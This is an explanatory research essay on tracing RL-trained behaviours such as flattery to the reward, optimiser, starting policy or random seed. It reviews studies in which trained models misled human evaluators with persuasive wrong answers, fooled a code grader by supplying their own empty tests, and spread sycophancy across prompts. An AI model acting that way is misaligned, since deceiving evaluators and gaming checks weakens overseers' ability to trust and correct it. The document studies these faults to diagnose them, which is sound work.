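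Data contamination is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

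Contamination can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of an OLMo model with random rewards and found large gains on newly generated arithmetic, though only in mid-training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the other tasks tested.

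Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of advantage for the correct ones is n(G − n)/G. This loss is the same whether 2 or 14 of 16 answers are correct. It also equals the total advantage correct answers would have under a perfect reward, so the expected push toward correct answers is zero however strong the model is. The argument helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy should rise on average.

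A controlled experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that the results of training depend on something about the model besides the quality of its responses. They trained two OLMo checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs with responses from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. This is an interaction between the starting policy and the rest of the training setup.

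The prompt mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every arithmetic question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, none of the 32 runs exceeded 23%. Even with a random reward, then, the prompts can push training in a particular direction.

These effects vary a lot from run to run. Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO improve the policy with one seed and damage it with another. In the most responsive checkpoint that Mao and colleagues tested, the average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs. If half of all runs show a large effect, there is a 25% chance that neither of two control runs will show one. The company would need five control runs to reduce that chance to about 3%.

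*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the area, considers the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The company can still use the control, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a standard diagnostic, because it only needs to know whether flattery grows in its own setup without an informative reward. A simple test is to shuffle the real reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of scores but breaks their link with content. Giving every response the same score would not work, because GRPO's advantages would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

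### Is the length bias in the reward or the algorithm?

Some faults in an algorithm appear only when the reward is informative, so a random reward can't reveal them all. The clearest example is response length, which often increases after reinforcement learning. Researchers have found causes in both the reward and the algorithm.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after PPO. On long-form question answering, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer responses. On technical questions, it rose by 0.89 overall and by 0.48 among responses of similar length. The company could apply the same method to flattery by measuring the reward gain separately for flattering and plain answers.

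The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. On long-form questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting one in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On dialogue the figures were 64% and 63%. The researchers also rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. For the long-form questions, this changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Much of what it had learned from the original data was apparently a preference for length.

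Changes to PPO also shortened the responses. On long-form questions, ordinary PPO increased the average length from 100 tokens to 230, while three modified versions kept it between 120 and 128. Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models were the dominant source of the bias, because length still increased under every modification. But this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward model from that of PPO. One modification tripled λ, which by the formula for the optimum cuts the effect of any reward gap on the log odds to a third. We should expect that change to shorten responses even if the reward model caused all the lengthening.

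Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO algorithm itself can make wrong answers longer, even when the reward checks only correctness. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token and one with 1,000 tokens receives 0.001. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and performance did not suffer. They found the same division in every popular implementation of PPO they examined, and the changes that Singhal and colleagues made to PPO did not include removing it.

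With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common for responses of any length. The unequal weights then cancel on average, so the company could run the random-reward control and not see this bias. To test for it, the company has to change the algorithm while keeping the real reward.

How much the division matters depends on the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, where contributions from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. In GSPO, correct answers come to dominate the updates, and responses tend to get shorter.

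Changing the reward can also reverse the direction of a tendency. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a reward that favoured short responses and tested four strengths of length correction, from none to full. Response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, respectively. The full correction still left a bias because it reversed the relationship between length and reward among incorrect answers. A team that tried only the uncorrected and fully corrected rewards might have concluded that the correction was too strong, when no single correction could suit both correct and incorrect responses.

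A team can separate the two sources by training with and without a length correction in the reward, and with and without the division in the algorithm. The four combinations show how much each source contributes and whether one matters more when the other is present. The company may need this design too, because if flattering answers tend to be longer, a bias toward length could increase flattery even though neither the reward model nor the algorithm favours flattery itself.

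### Matching the results to a source

The table shows what each source of flattery alone would produce. The third column covers matched responses and best-of-n, and the last gives the average over several runs with a random reward.

| Source | Reference policy | Reward models' preferences | Policies trained on other reward models | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Already flatters | No consistent preference | Flatter about as much as before | Still flatters |
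| One reward model | Seldom flatters | Only the original prefers flattery | Seldom flatter | Seldom flatters |
| Shared preference data | Seldom flatters | Those trained on the data prefer flattery | Flatter if the reward model learned from the same data | Seldom flatters |
| Optimiser | Seldom flatters | No consistent preference | Flatter until the algorithm changes | May flatter |
| Interaction | Varies | Depends on which policy wrote the responses | Flatter only in some combinations | Varies |

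The company should call flattery a policy tendency only with respect to the replacements it has tried. Persistence across five seeds on the company's own ratings is a much weaker finding than persistence with two other groups of raters and another base model.

Several sources often contribute at once, and log odds give a rough way to divide the effect between them. Suppose the reference policy flatters 10% of the time and policies trained on the original reward model average 45%. Policies trained on replacement reward models, built from other ratings and base models, average 18%, and those trained on shuffled scores average 12%. Compared with the reference policy, the original reward model raises the log odds of flattery by 2.0, the replacements by 0.68 and the shuffled scores by 0.20. About a tenth of the original increase therefore occurs without an informative reward, another quarter with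 the replacements, and the remaining two thirds is specific to the original reward model.

These shares are approximate. They assume that the sources add in log odds, which the exact optimum justifies for reward gaps but not for the effects of the algorithm. The shuffled-score runs also miss any bias that appears only when the reward is informative, and some of that bias may be in the quarter that looks like a preference shared by the replacements. If changing the algorithm lowers the 18% as well as the 45%, the company should attribute less to the reward models.

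## What have two investigations of suspected reward artifacts shown?

A full test for a reward artifact would measure the reference policy, score matched responses and retrain on other rewards, but real investigations seldom do all three. One group of researchers re-examined a published finding that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and OpenAI investigated why its models were mentioning goblins increasingly often. Both found a plausible fault in the reward, but both changed several things at once when they corrected it, which makes it harder to tell how much of the behavior the reward caused.

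### The claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. In the question-answering task, the policy had to choose between two answers to questions about stories averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve algorithmic problems.

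They tried two reward models for question answering. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

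The researchers then hired people to judge the policy's answers from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the story, and ten students had ten minutes per program. The last column of the table covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
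|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The evaluators' error rates rose significantly in all of them (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), but this test accounts only for differences between evaluators, not for how much the result would change if the researchers trained the policy again.

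Wen and colleagues also replaced the reward with one that paid only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This is good evidence that the misleading behaviour depended on the reward. But the new reward for question answering ignored the argument completely, so it removed the incentive to persuade as well as the errors in judging. The control also leaves open whether ordinary human ratings would have the same effect or whether these particular rewards had an unusual fault. This matters a great deal because the paper's main claim was that the behaviour emerges from standard practice.

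### What the reward model and the policy could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) began as a plan to extend the original work to feedback from AI. Chandna et al. reran the original code for question answering with the general reward model and, as in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", in about 98% of answers.

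The starting checkpoint that the original researchers released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, so at least some of the bias toward that letter came from supervised fine-tuning. Someone who looked only at the trained policy could easily have attributed all of it to the reward.

The code had two larger problems. It gave the reward model the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It gave the policy only the first few hundred tokens of the story. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, it judged that about 86% to 88% did not.

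A reward model that isn't given the story has little basis for scoring a correct answer above a wrong one that is argued equally well. It can still score a convincing argument above a clumsy one, so training with it should mainly make answers more persuasive.

The shortened stories also limited how much a better reward could have helped. Suppose the policy has enough text to answer 12% of the questions and must guess between two answers on the rest. Its expected accuracy then can't exceed 56% (12% plus half of the remaining 88%), unless the questions themselves give clues.

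Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these limits. A table in that paper's appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers therefore had no good reason to conclude from the table that the reward model didn't receive the story.

### Three corrections at once

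Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy in a corrected setup that gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required replacing Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of afterwards, and the reward model got fuller instructions for judging. The new model also needed some retuning of the learning rate and KL penalty.

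In this setup, accuracy rose along with the reward. To find out how much the story text mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without a story, but kept the other changes.

| Language model | Story text | Prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Missing or shortened | Original | From about 52% to about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | Full | Revised | From 49% to 72% |
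| Llama 3.1 | Missing or shortened | Revised | Stayed close to chance |

The last two rows differ only in the text, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how the text affects accuracy. Without the full story, the policy learned little. The gap of about 20 points is large, though the article doesn't report the spread across seeds. The policy's text and the reward model's text also changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

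The original pattern, in which reward rises as accuracy falls, is harder to explain because it did not come back when the researchers removed the text again. If the missing text were enough to cause the pattern on its own, the pattern should have returned. The researchers' summary still attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

Two explanations fit all three rows. Llama 2 or the original prompts might have caused the pattern regardless of what text was available. Or the pattern might have occurred only when missing text was combined with the old model or prompts, so correcting any one of them would remove it. Giving Llama 2 the full stories would have removed the pattern only under the second explanation. The average story doesn't fit into Llama 2's context, so that experiment would work only with the shorter stories in the dataset.

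Two options each for the model, the text and the prompts give eight combinations. The researchers ran three, and the two that pair Llama 2 with full text are mostly impossible. Of the remaining three, the most useful to run would be Llama 3.1 with the original prompts and the shortened stories. If the pattern returned, changing the prompts would be necessary to remove it. If it didn't, changing the model would be enough.

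The researchers say they lacked the budget for more. With full stories, each run took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors, or about 24 processor-days. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for access.

### How much of the original finding is left?

The re-examination tested one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The corrected policy's higher accuracy doesn't show that its wrong answers were less convincing. Chandna and colleagues reasonably argue that a policy would have to exploit its reward model before it could learn to exploit people, but a policy could become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time.

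This would still be less harmful than the original result. Suppose 51% of answers are wrong before training and evaluators accept 47% of those, so about 24% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If training reduces wrong answers to 28% but evaluators now accept 70% of them, that share falls to about 20%. Errors would mislead evaluators less often, even though evaluators would be worse at spotting them.

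In the programming setup, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's output to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check. They did not retrain this policy, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. The original finding therefore holds up best in programming, although that setup had the fewest evaluators and the weakest statistical evidence.

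The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to their design. They had never instructed the policy to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that shortening inputs is common in popular reinforcement-learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long source.

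The last point is only partly convincing. Their own evaluators could consult the story for three minutes, while the reward model was given none of it. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier study the design was based on gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. But people often rate answers they have no practical way of checking, and a reward model trained on those ratings may be in much the same position as this one.

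Both sides accept that the rewards were flawed but disagree about how typical the flaws are. The experiments are better evidence about RLHF with a reward that can't check the answer than about RLHF in general. More runs could show which flaw matters most, but deciding whether it is typical requires looking at the pipelines developers use.

### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch in November 2025, and a larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

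ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

That concentration alone doesn't show whether the reward or the prompt was responsible, because an instruction to be playful might produce goblins without any special training. Comparing model versions helps. PC Gamer's article, also called *Where the goblins came from*, lists the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt stayed roughly the same, a change in the model must have caused most of the Nerdy increase.

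OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to examine responses from reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, Codex compared the scores of responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing responses to the same task removes differences between tasks, but the responses may differ in other ways. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Editing out the goblins and scoring the responses again would show whether the word itself raised the score. If creature words were unrelated to the reward, responses containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. The reported figure is 76.2%, but its strength is hard to judge because OpenAI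 gives neither the number of datasets nor the average difference in score.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt during training. When a behaviour is rare, an equal proportional rise is about the same as an equal rise in log odds. We would expect an equal rise in log odds if training had changed something that the model uses both with and without the prompt.

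In actual use, however, mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under the default personality. The usage figures compare two released models, while the training figures follow one model over time, so they don't contradict each other. The training figures don't show that the habit spread equally to all ChatGPT users.

Controlled experiments make the spread plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a single system prompt to train a small Qwen model to write code. The model could fool the grader by supplying its own empty test. It cheated in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt, 41.8% with the default prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating.

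They also fine-tuned models on examples that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses with that prompt and 50.5% with others. After training with a prompt called Playful Mentor, the rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others. So a habit learned under a playful prompt can appear mostly when that prompt is used.

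Earlier training can weaken that separation. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. The difference in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, so earlier stages may have influenced how far the goblin mentions spread. The goblin experiments used direct imitation in much smaller models, so the rates they measured can't be applied to GPT-5.4.

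### When an artifact becomes part of the starting model

OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. If responses that had used that personality dropped to the rate found elsewhere, we would expect total mentions to fall by about two thirds. We can't tell from this fall what the reward had done, because OpenAI had changed the prompts people used, not the trained model.

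For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. It doesn't report a run that removed only the reward signal. Making both changes was sensible if the aim was to get rid of the goblins, but if future models mention them less, it won't be clear how much each change contributed.

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI identified the cause. ChatGPT never offered a Nerdy personality for GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality wasn't in use. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning had made the words more common, and some of the resulting responses became training examples for the next model. Given the timing, the old reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI describes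 no training run without the reused examples that could settle this.

Reusing responses in this way can make a reward artifact look like a policy tendency. Suppose the company with the flattering model uses its responses to fine-tune a successor, then trains five copies of that successor, each with a different new reward model. All five policies may flatter, because the reference policy already does. The company would then classify the flattery as a tendency of the successor, even though a quirk in the old reward model caused it. To discover this, the company would have to remove the old responses from the fine-tuning data and repeat the fine-tuning too.

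### What a change to the reward alone can show

Neither investigation included the kind of experiment reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass. The other used about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five seeds, and Zhang repeated the experiment with three model families.

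In the main model family, the original tests rewarded some incorrect programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests, about 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests. But the rate of these false passes was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. On new tasks, models trained with the additional tests ended only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained without them, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before training, the models already wrote the same kinds of incorrect program.

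Training can therefore reward an error without making it more common, at least in small models over 400 training steps. OpenAI's evidence is stronger than a scoring audit alone, because OpenAI also saw goblin mentions increase during training in the responses that received the suspect reward. But the increase could still have had another cause, such as a different reward or an earlier change to the data.

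The next table compares what the two investigations learned from each kind of test.

| Test | Misleading answers | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the inputs | Full text greatly improved what training could achieve | Mentions depended strongly on the personality prompt |
| Scoring matched outputs | Not reported | The Nerdy reward usually favoured creature words |
| Retraining | The original pattern disappeared after several changes | No run isolated the reward |

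Each investigation could have used the other's method. Chandna and colleagues could have scored correct and incorrect arguments for the same questions, with and without the story. This would have shown directly, without any reinforcement learning, whether the reward model could recognise a correct answer when given the story. OpenAI could have trained two policies from one checkpoint, with and without the Nerdy reward, and counted mentions of goblins under both prompts. Starting from a checkpoint whose training data contained no reused goblin responses would also have shown whether the reward could create the habit or only strengthen an existing one.

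## Does reshuffling the data reproduce the spread between full reruns?

If OpenAI had trained two policies from one checkpoint, with and without the Nerdy reward, a difference in goblin mentions would have been weak evidence of the reward's effect unless it was larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The simplest way to estimate how much such runs differ is to repeat the training with the data in a new random order. In the experiments so far, reshuffled runs vary in loss and accuracy about as much as runs in which the initial parameters change too. But equal spread in accuracy doesn't guarantee equal spread in flattery, and reshuffling one stage leaves out the variation that earlier stages contribute.

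### Large effects from a very small layer

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, varied data order and initial parameters independently. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model, with 340 million parameters, on four language tasks. Fine-tuning BERT adds a final layer, with random starting values, that turns the model's output into a choice between two labels. On three of the tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting values for this layer with 25 data orders and trained a model for each of the 625 combinations. On the fourth, which has far more training data, they used 15 of each.

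On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores over all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The standard deviation was 5.8 points when only the data order varied and 5.9 when only the final layer's starting values varied. Reshuffling alone therefore reproduced nearly all the spread, but so did redrawing the final layer, which holds only 2,048 parameters, or 0.0006% of the model.

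If starting values and data order contributed separately, the combined variance would be 5.8² + 5.9², or about 68, but it was only 37. Most of the variation came from particular combinations, in which a data order that worked well with one set of starting values worked badly with another. On average over data orders, the choice of starting values accounts for roughly 10% of the variance, and the choice of order for about 6%. The rest comes from the combinations and any other randomness in training, which can't be separated because each combination ran only once. Yang and Park got a similar result in pretraining with a hundred pairings of initial parameters and data orders.

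Because the starting values account for that 10% of the variance, the earlier formula for correlated repeats implies that even unlimited reshuffles from one set of starting values estimate the average result only about as precisely as ten runs that redraw both the starting values and the data order. On a task about grammatical sentences, where the starting values account for about a fifth of the variance, the equivalent is about five runs. A team that only reshuffles will get the width of the distribution nearly right but may get its centre slightly wrong.

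Much of the spread on the three smaller datasets came from failed runs, which never learned the task and scored about as well as a model that always picks the most common label. The standard deviations may therefore be similar mainly because bad data orders and bad starting values caused failures about equally often. On the fourth task, judging whether film reviews are positive, the standard deviation over all runs was only 0.28 points.

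Dodge and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between the best and worst starting values, and between the best and worst data orders, on every task. But they picked the extremes after seeing the scores, which makes small p-values easy to get. Only two of the eight comparisons would remain significant after a simple correction for the number of possible pairs. One set of starting values ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which is harder to attribute to chance.

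### Why small differences grow

Each step of gradient descent measures how the loss on a small batch of examples changes with the parameters, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces it. The same batch has a different effect at different points in training because the gradient depends on the current parameters. Suppose training visits batch A and then batch B. Let θ be the parameters at the start, η the learning rate, and g_A and g_B the two batches' gradients at θ. H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives, which show how each gradient changes as the parameters move. After both steps the parameters are approximately

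θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B, so the two results differ by

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The learning rate is usually well below 0.01, so its square is tiny and swapping two neighbouring batches has almost no immediate effect. Most language models are trained with optimisers that also keep running averages of past gradients. Batch order also matters through these averages, but its immediate effect is still small.

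Whether a small difference between two runs then grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the loss. If the runs differ by δ and then see the same batch, the difference becomes (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The difference shrinks in directions where the loss curves gently upward and grows in directions where the loss curves downward. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

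Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that a tiny change to a single parameter can start this growth. They trained a small image classifier twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent, about 0.0000000005. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished at about 90%, but over many such runs, the one-parameter change produced nearly as much variation in the final results as all the usual sources of randomness combined. In a linear model, whose loss is convex, the same change had almost no effect throughout training.

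The researchers also varied the usual sources of variation one at a time, with 100 runs for each. Reshuffling the data gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.25 points, new initial parameters gave 0.23, and random image edits such as flips gave 0.23. Rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic, which alter a single operation by about 0.003%, gave 0.22. Varying everything together gave 0.26. Whichever source the researchers varied, two of the resulting models disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images.

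These results explain how such a small layer could matter so much in BERT. If almost any disturbance produces almost all the variation, reshuffling matches the full spread only because it sets off the same instability as new initial parameters do. A team could get a similar spread by changing a single parameter. This may be less true of language models. The image classifier went through its data 500 times, which gave small differences a long time to grow, while a post-training stage may last only a few hundred steps.

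### Pretraining in a new order

*Pre-training under infinite compute* repeats the comparison for language models with 300 million parameters. The researchers trained five models with new initial parameters and a new data order, five with only new initial parameters, and five with only a new order. They trained each model on the same 200 million tokens of web text, repeated 16 times. The next table compares the results with those from the two earlier experiments. It shows standard deviations in percentage points, except where it gives another measure.

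| Experiment | Runs per condition | New order only | New initial parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentences with the same meaning | 25 × 25 grid | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| BERT, whether one sentence implies another | 25 × 25 grid | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| BERT, grammatical sentences (correlation) | 25 × 25 grid | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| BERT, film reviews | 15 × 15 grid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
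| Image classifier | 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Language model pretraining (loss) | 5 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 |

For the image classifier, the last column also includes the random image edits and the rounding differences. For BERT, "initial parameters" means only the final layer.

In the pretraining experiment, reshuffling alone produced a standard deviation 88% as large as changing both seeds did. This ratio is imprecise because each standard deviation was estimated from only five runs. If the losses are roughly normal, an estimate from k runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(k − 1)), which is 35% for k = 5. Allowing for error in both estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 0.3 to 2.7. Reducing the relative standard error of each estimate to 10% would take about 51 runs per condition.

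In the pretraining experiment, the variances from data order and initial parameters don't add up to the total either. Varying only the order gave a standard deviation of 0.0072, and varying only the initial parameters gave 0.0076. If the two contributions were independent, varying both would give √(0.0072² + 0.0076²), or 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. With only five runs per condition, chance could explain that gap. The image classifiers are better evidence, since the variances from their four separate sources sum to 3.2 times the variance from all four together. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the spread the data order causes. In the pretraining experiment, the order would account for 77% of the variance and the initial parameters for 86%, which is more than 100% in total.

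The same researchers found a second sign that reshuffled models differ. They averaged the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Averaging models that differed only in data order gave most of the benefit, and slightly more than averaging models that differed only in initial parameters. So reshuffling changed which text each model predicted well, even though the models' average losses were within a fraction of a percent of each other.

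*PolyPythias* trained models of each size with ten seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the data order. Here too, average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the models often got different questions right. Agreement between models, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On a four-option question, two models with that κ would give the same answer about 62% of the time if they chose each option equally often.

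Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had a sudden jump in loss during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 smaller runs failed this way. If one run in five fails like this, there is a 33% chance that five repeats will include no failures, and their standard deviation would then be far too small. We can't tell from these runs whether the initial parameters or the data order caused the failures, because the seed changed both.

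At 160 million parameters, the project also released three models that differ only in their data seed and three that differ only in their initial parameters. However, the data seed changes more than the order, because the training program shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end and then cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Models with different seeds therefore learn from different sequences, with different documents next to each other and cuts in different places. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cuts the text first and then shuffles the pieces, which changes only their order. It also keeps that order for every pass through the data, so a program that reshuffles before each pass might give a slightly different spread.

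Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues compared these two sets of models in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They estimated how far each training example moved a model toward its final parameters, and which subjects the most influential examples came from. In most models, literature mattered more early in pretraining, and science and computing mattered more later. This pattern was highly consistent when only the initial parameters changed, and varied somewhat more when the data seed changed.

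This is weak evidence that order matters more than initial parameters. There were only three runs of each kind, and the comparison relies on looking at the patterns rather than estimating variance. Nishida and colleagues also took their examples from the data each model was training on at the time. A new data seed changes those examples, so some of the extra variation may come from the measurement. A model's final parameters are also only indirect evidence of its accuracy, and even less direct evidence of its tendency to flatter.

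### From accuracy to flattery

Validation loss averages over millions of tokens, so a habit that shows up in one conversation in a thousand barely affects it. Two sources of randomness can therefore produce the same spread in loss but very different spreads in the habit. The evidence from image classifiers is more reassuring, because they disagreed equally often whatever the source of randomness. But those disagreements were on ordinary test images, and the MultiBERTs' pretraining seeds mattered much more on deliberately tricky examples than on ordinary ones.

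*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives an idea of how much the spread between runs can depend on what is measured. Accuracy varied widely across the three runs, but all of them kept reasoning in Greek, and they failed to give their answer in the requested format 3%, 10% and 41% of the time. An estimate based on the noise in accuracy would have greatly understated the variation in format failures and greatly overstated it for the language of the reasoning. The seed set both the data order and the initial values of the small trained adapters, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

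Reshuffling may also be a weak test of any behaviour that comes from a particular group of examples. Suppose 200 of the company's 50,000 fine-tuning examples praise the user excessively. A random shuffle spreads them through the whole run, and their average position varies between shuffles by only about 2% of the run's length. If the behaviour depended on just five examples, their average position would vary by about 13%, and some shuffles would put most of them near the end, where fewer later examples could undo their effect. A company that suspects the timing of the 200 examples matters should deliberately move them all to the start or the end, because random reshuffling is very unlikely to produce a similar order.

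The bigger gap is between rerunning one stage and rerunning the whole pipeline, because reshuffling the post-training data misses all the variation from pretraining. In Yang and Park's experiment, repeating only the fine-tuning would have shown about half the spread found between runs that varied both pretraining and fine-tuning.

The same limitation applies to refusals in Chang and colleagues' models. Their post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, and reshuffling those examples would not have shown how much the pattern of refusals depended on the pretraining seed.

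Reshuffling the pretraining data would include this variation, but it takes as much compute as a full rerun that also redraws the initial parameters, so reshuffling saves compute only at a later training stage.

### Checking what the seed changed

A team that reports results over three seeds may not know what those seeds controlled. The seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* changed the initial parameters but not the data order. One line of code fixes this by resetting all the program's random number generators just before training starts.

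The paper offers some reassurance that its error bars are still reasonable. For example, the standard deviation across seeds on a test of visual reasoning was about 0.005, as expected from an ordinary set of seeds. But Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that the spread would look ordinary whether or not the data order changed, because new initial parameters alone can produce nearly all of it. The paper may still be right that fixing the fault would widen its error bars only modestly, since in the BERT experiments, varying the data order as well as the initial parameters raised the standard deviation by at most about a sixth.

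Checking whether the seed changed the data order is easy if the training program records which examples are in the first few hundred batches of each run, along with a checksum of the initial parameters. If two runs have the same list, the seed did not change the order. The record should cover the sequences the model receives after any joining and cutting, because a list of documents would miss the kind of change the *PolyPythias* seeds made.

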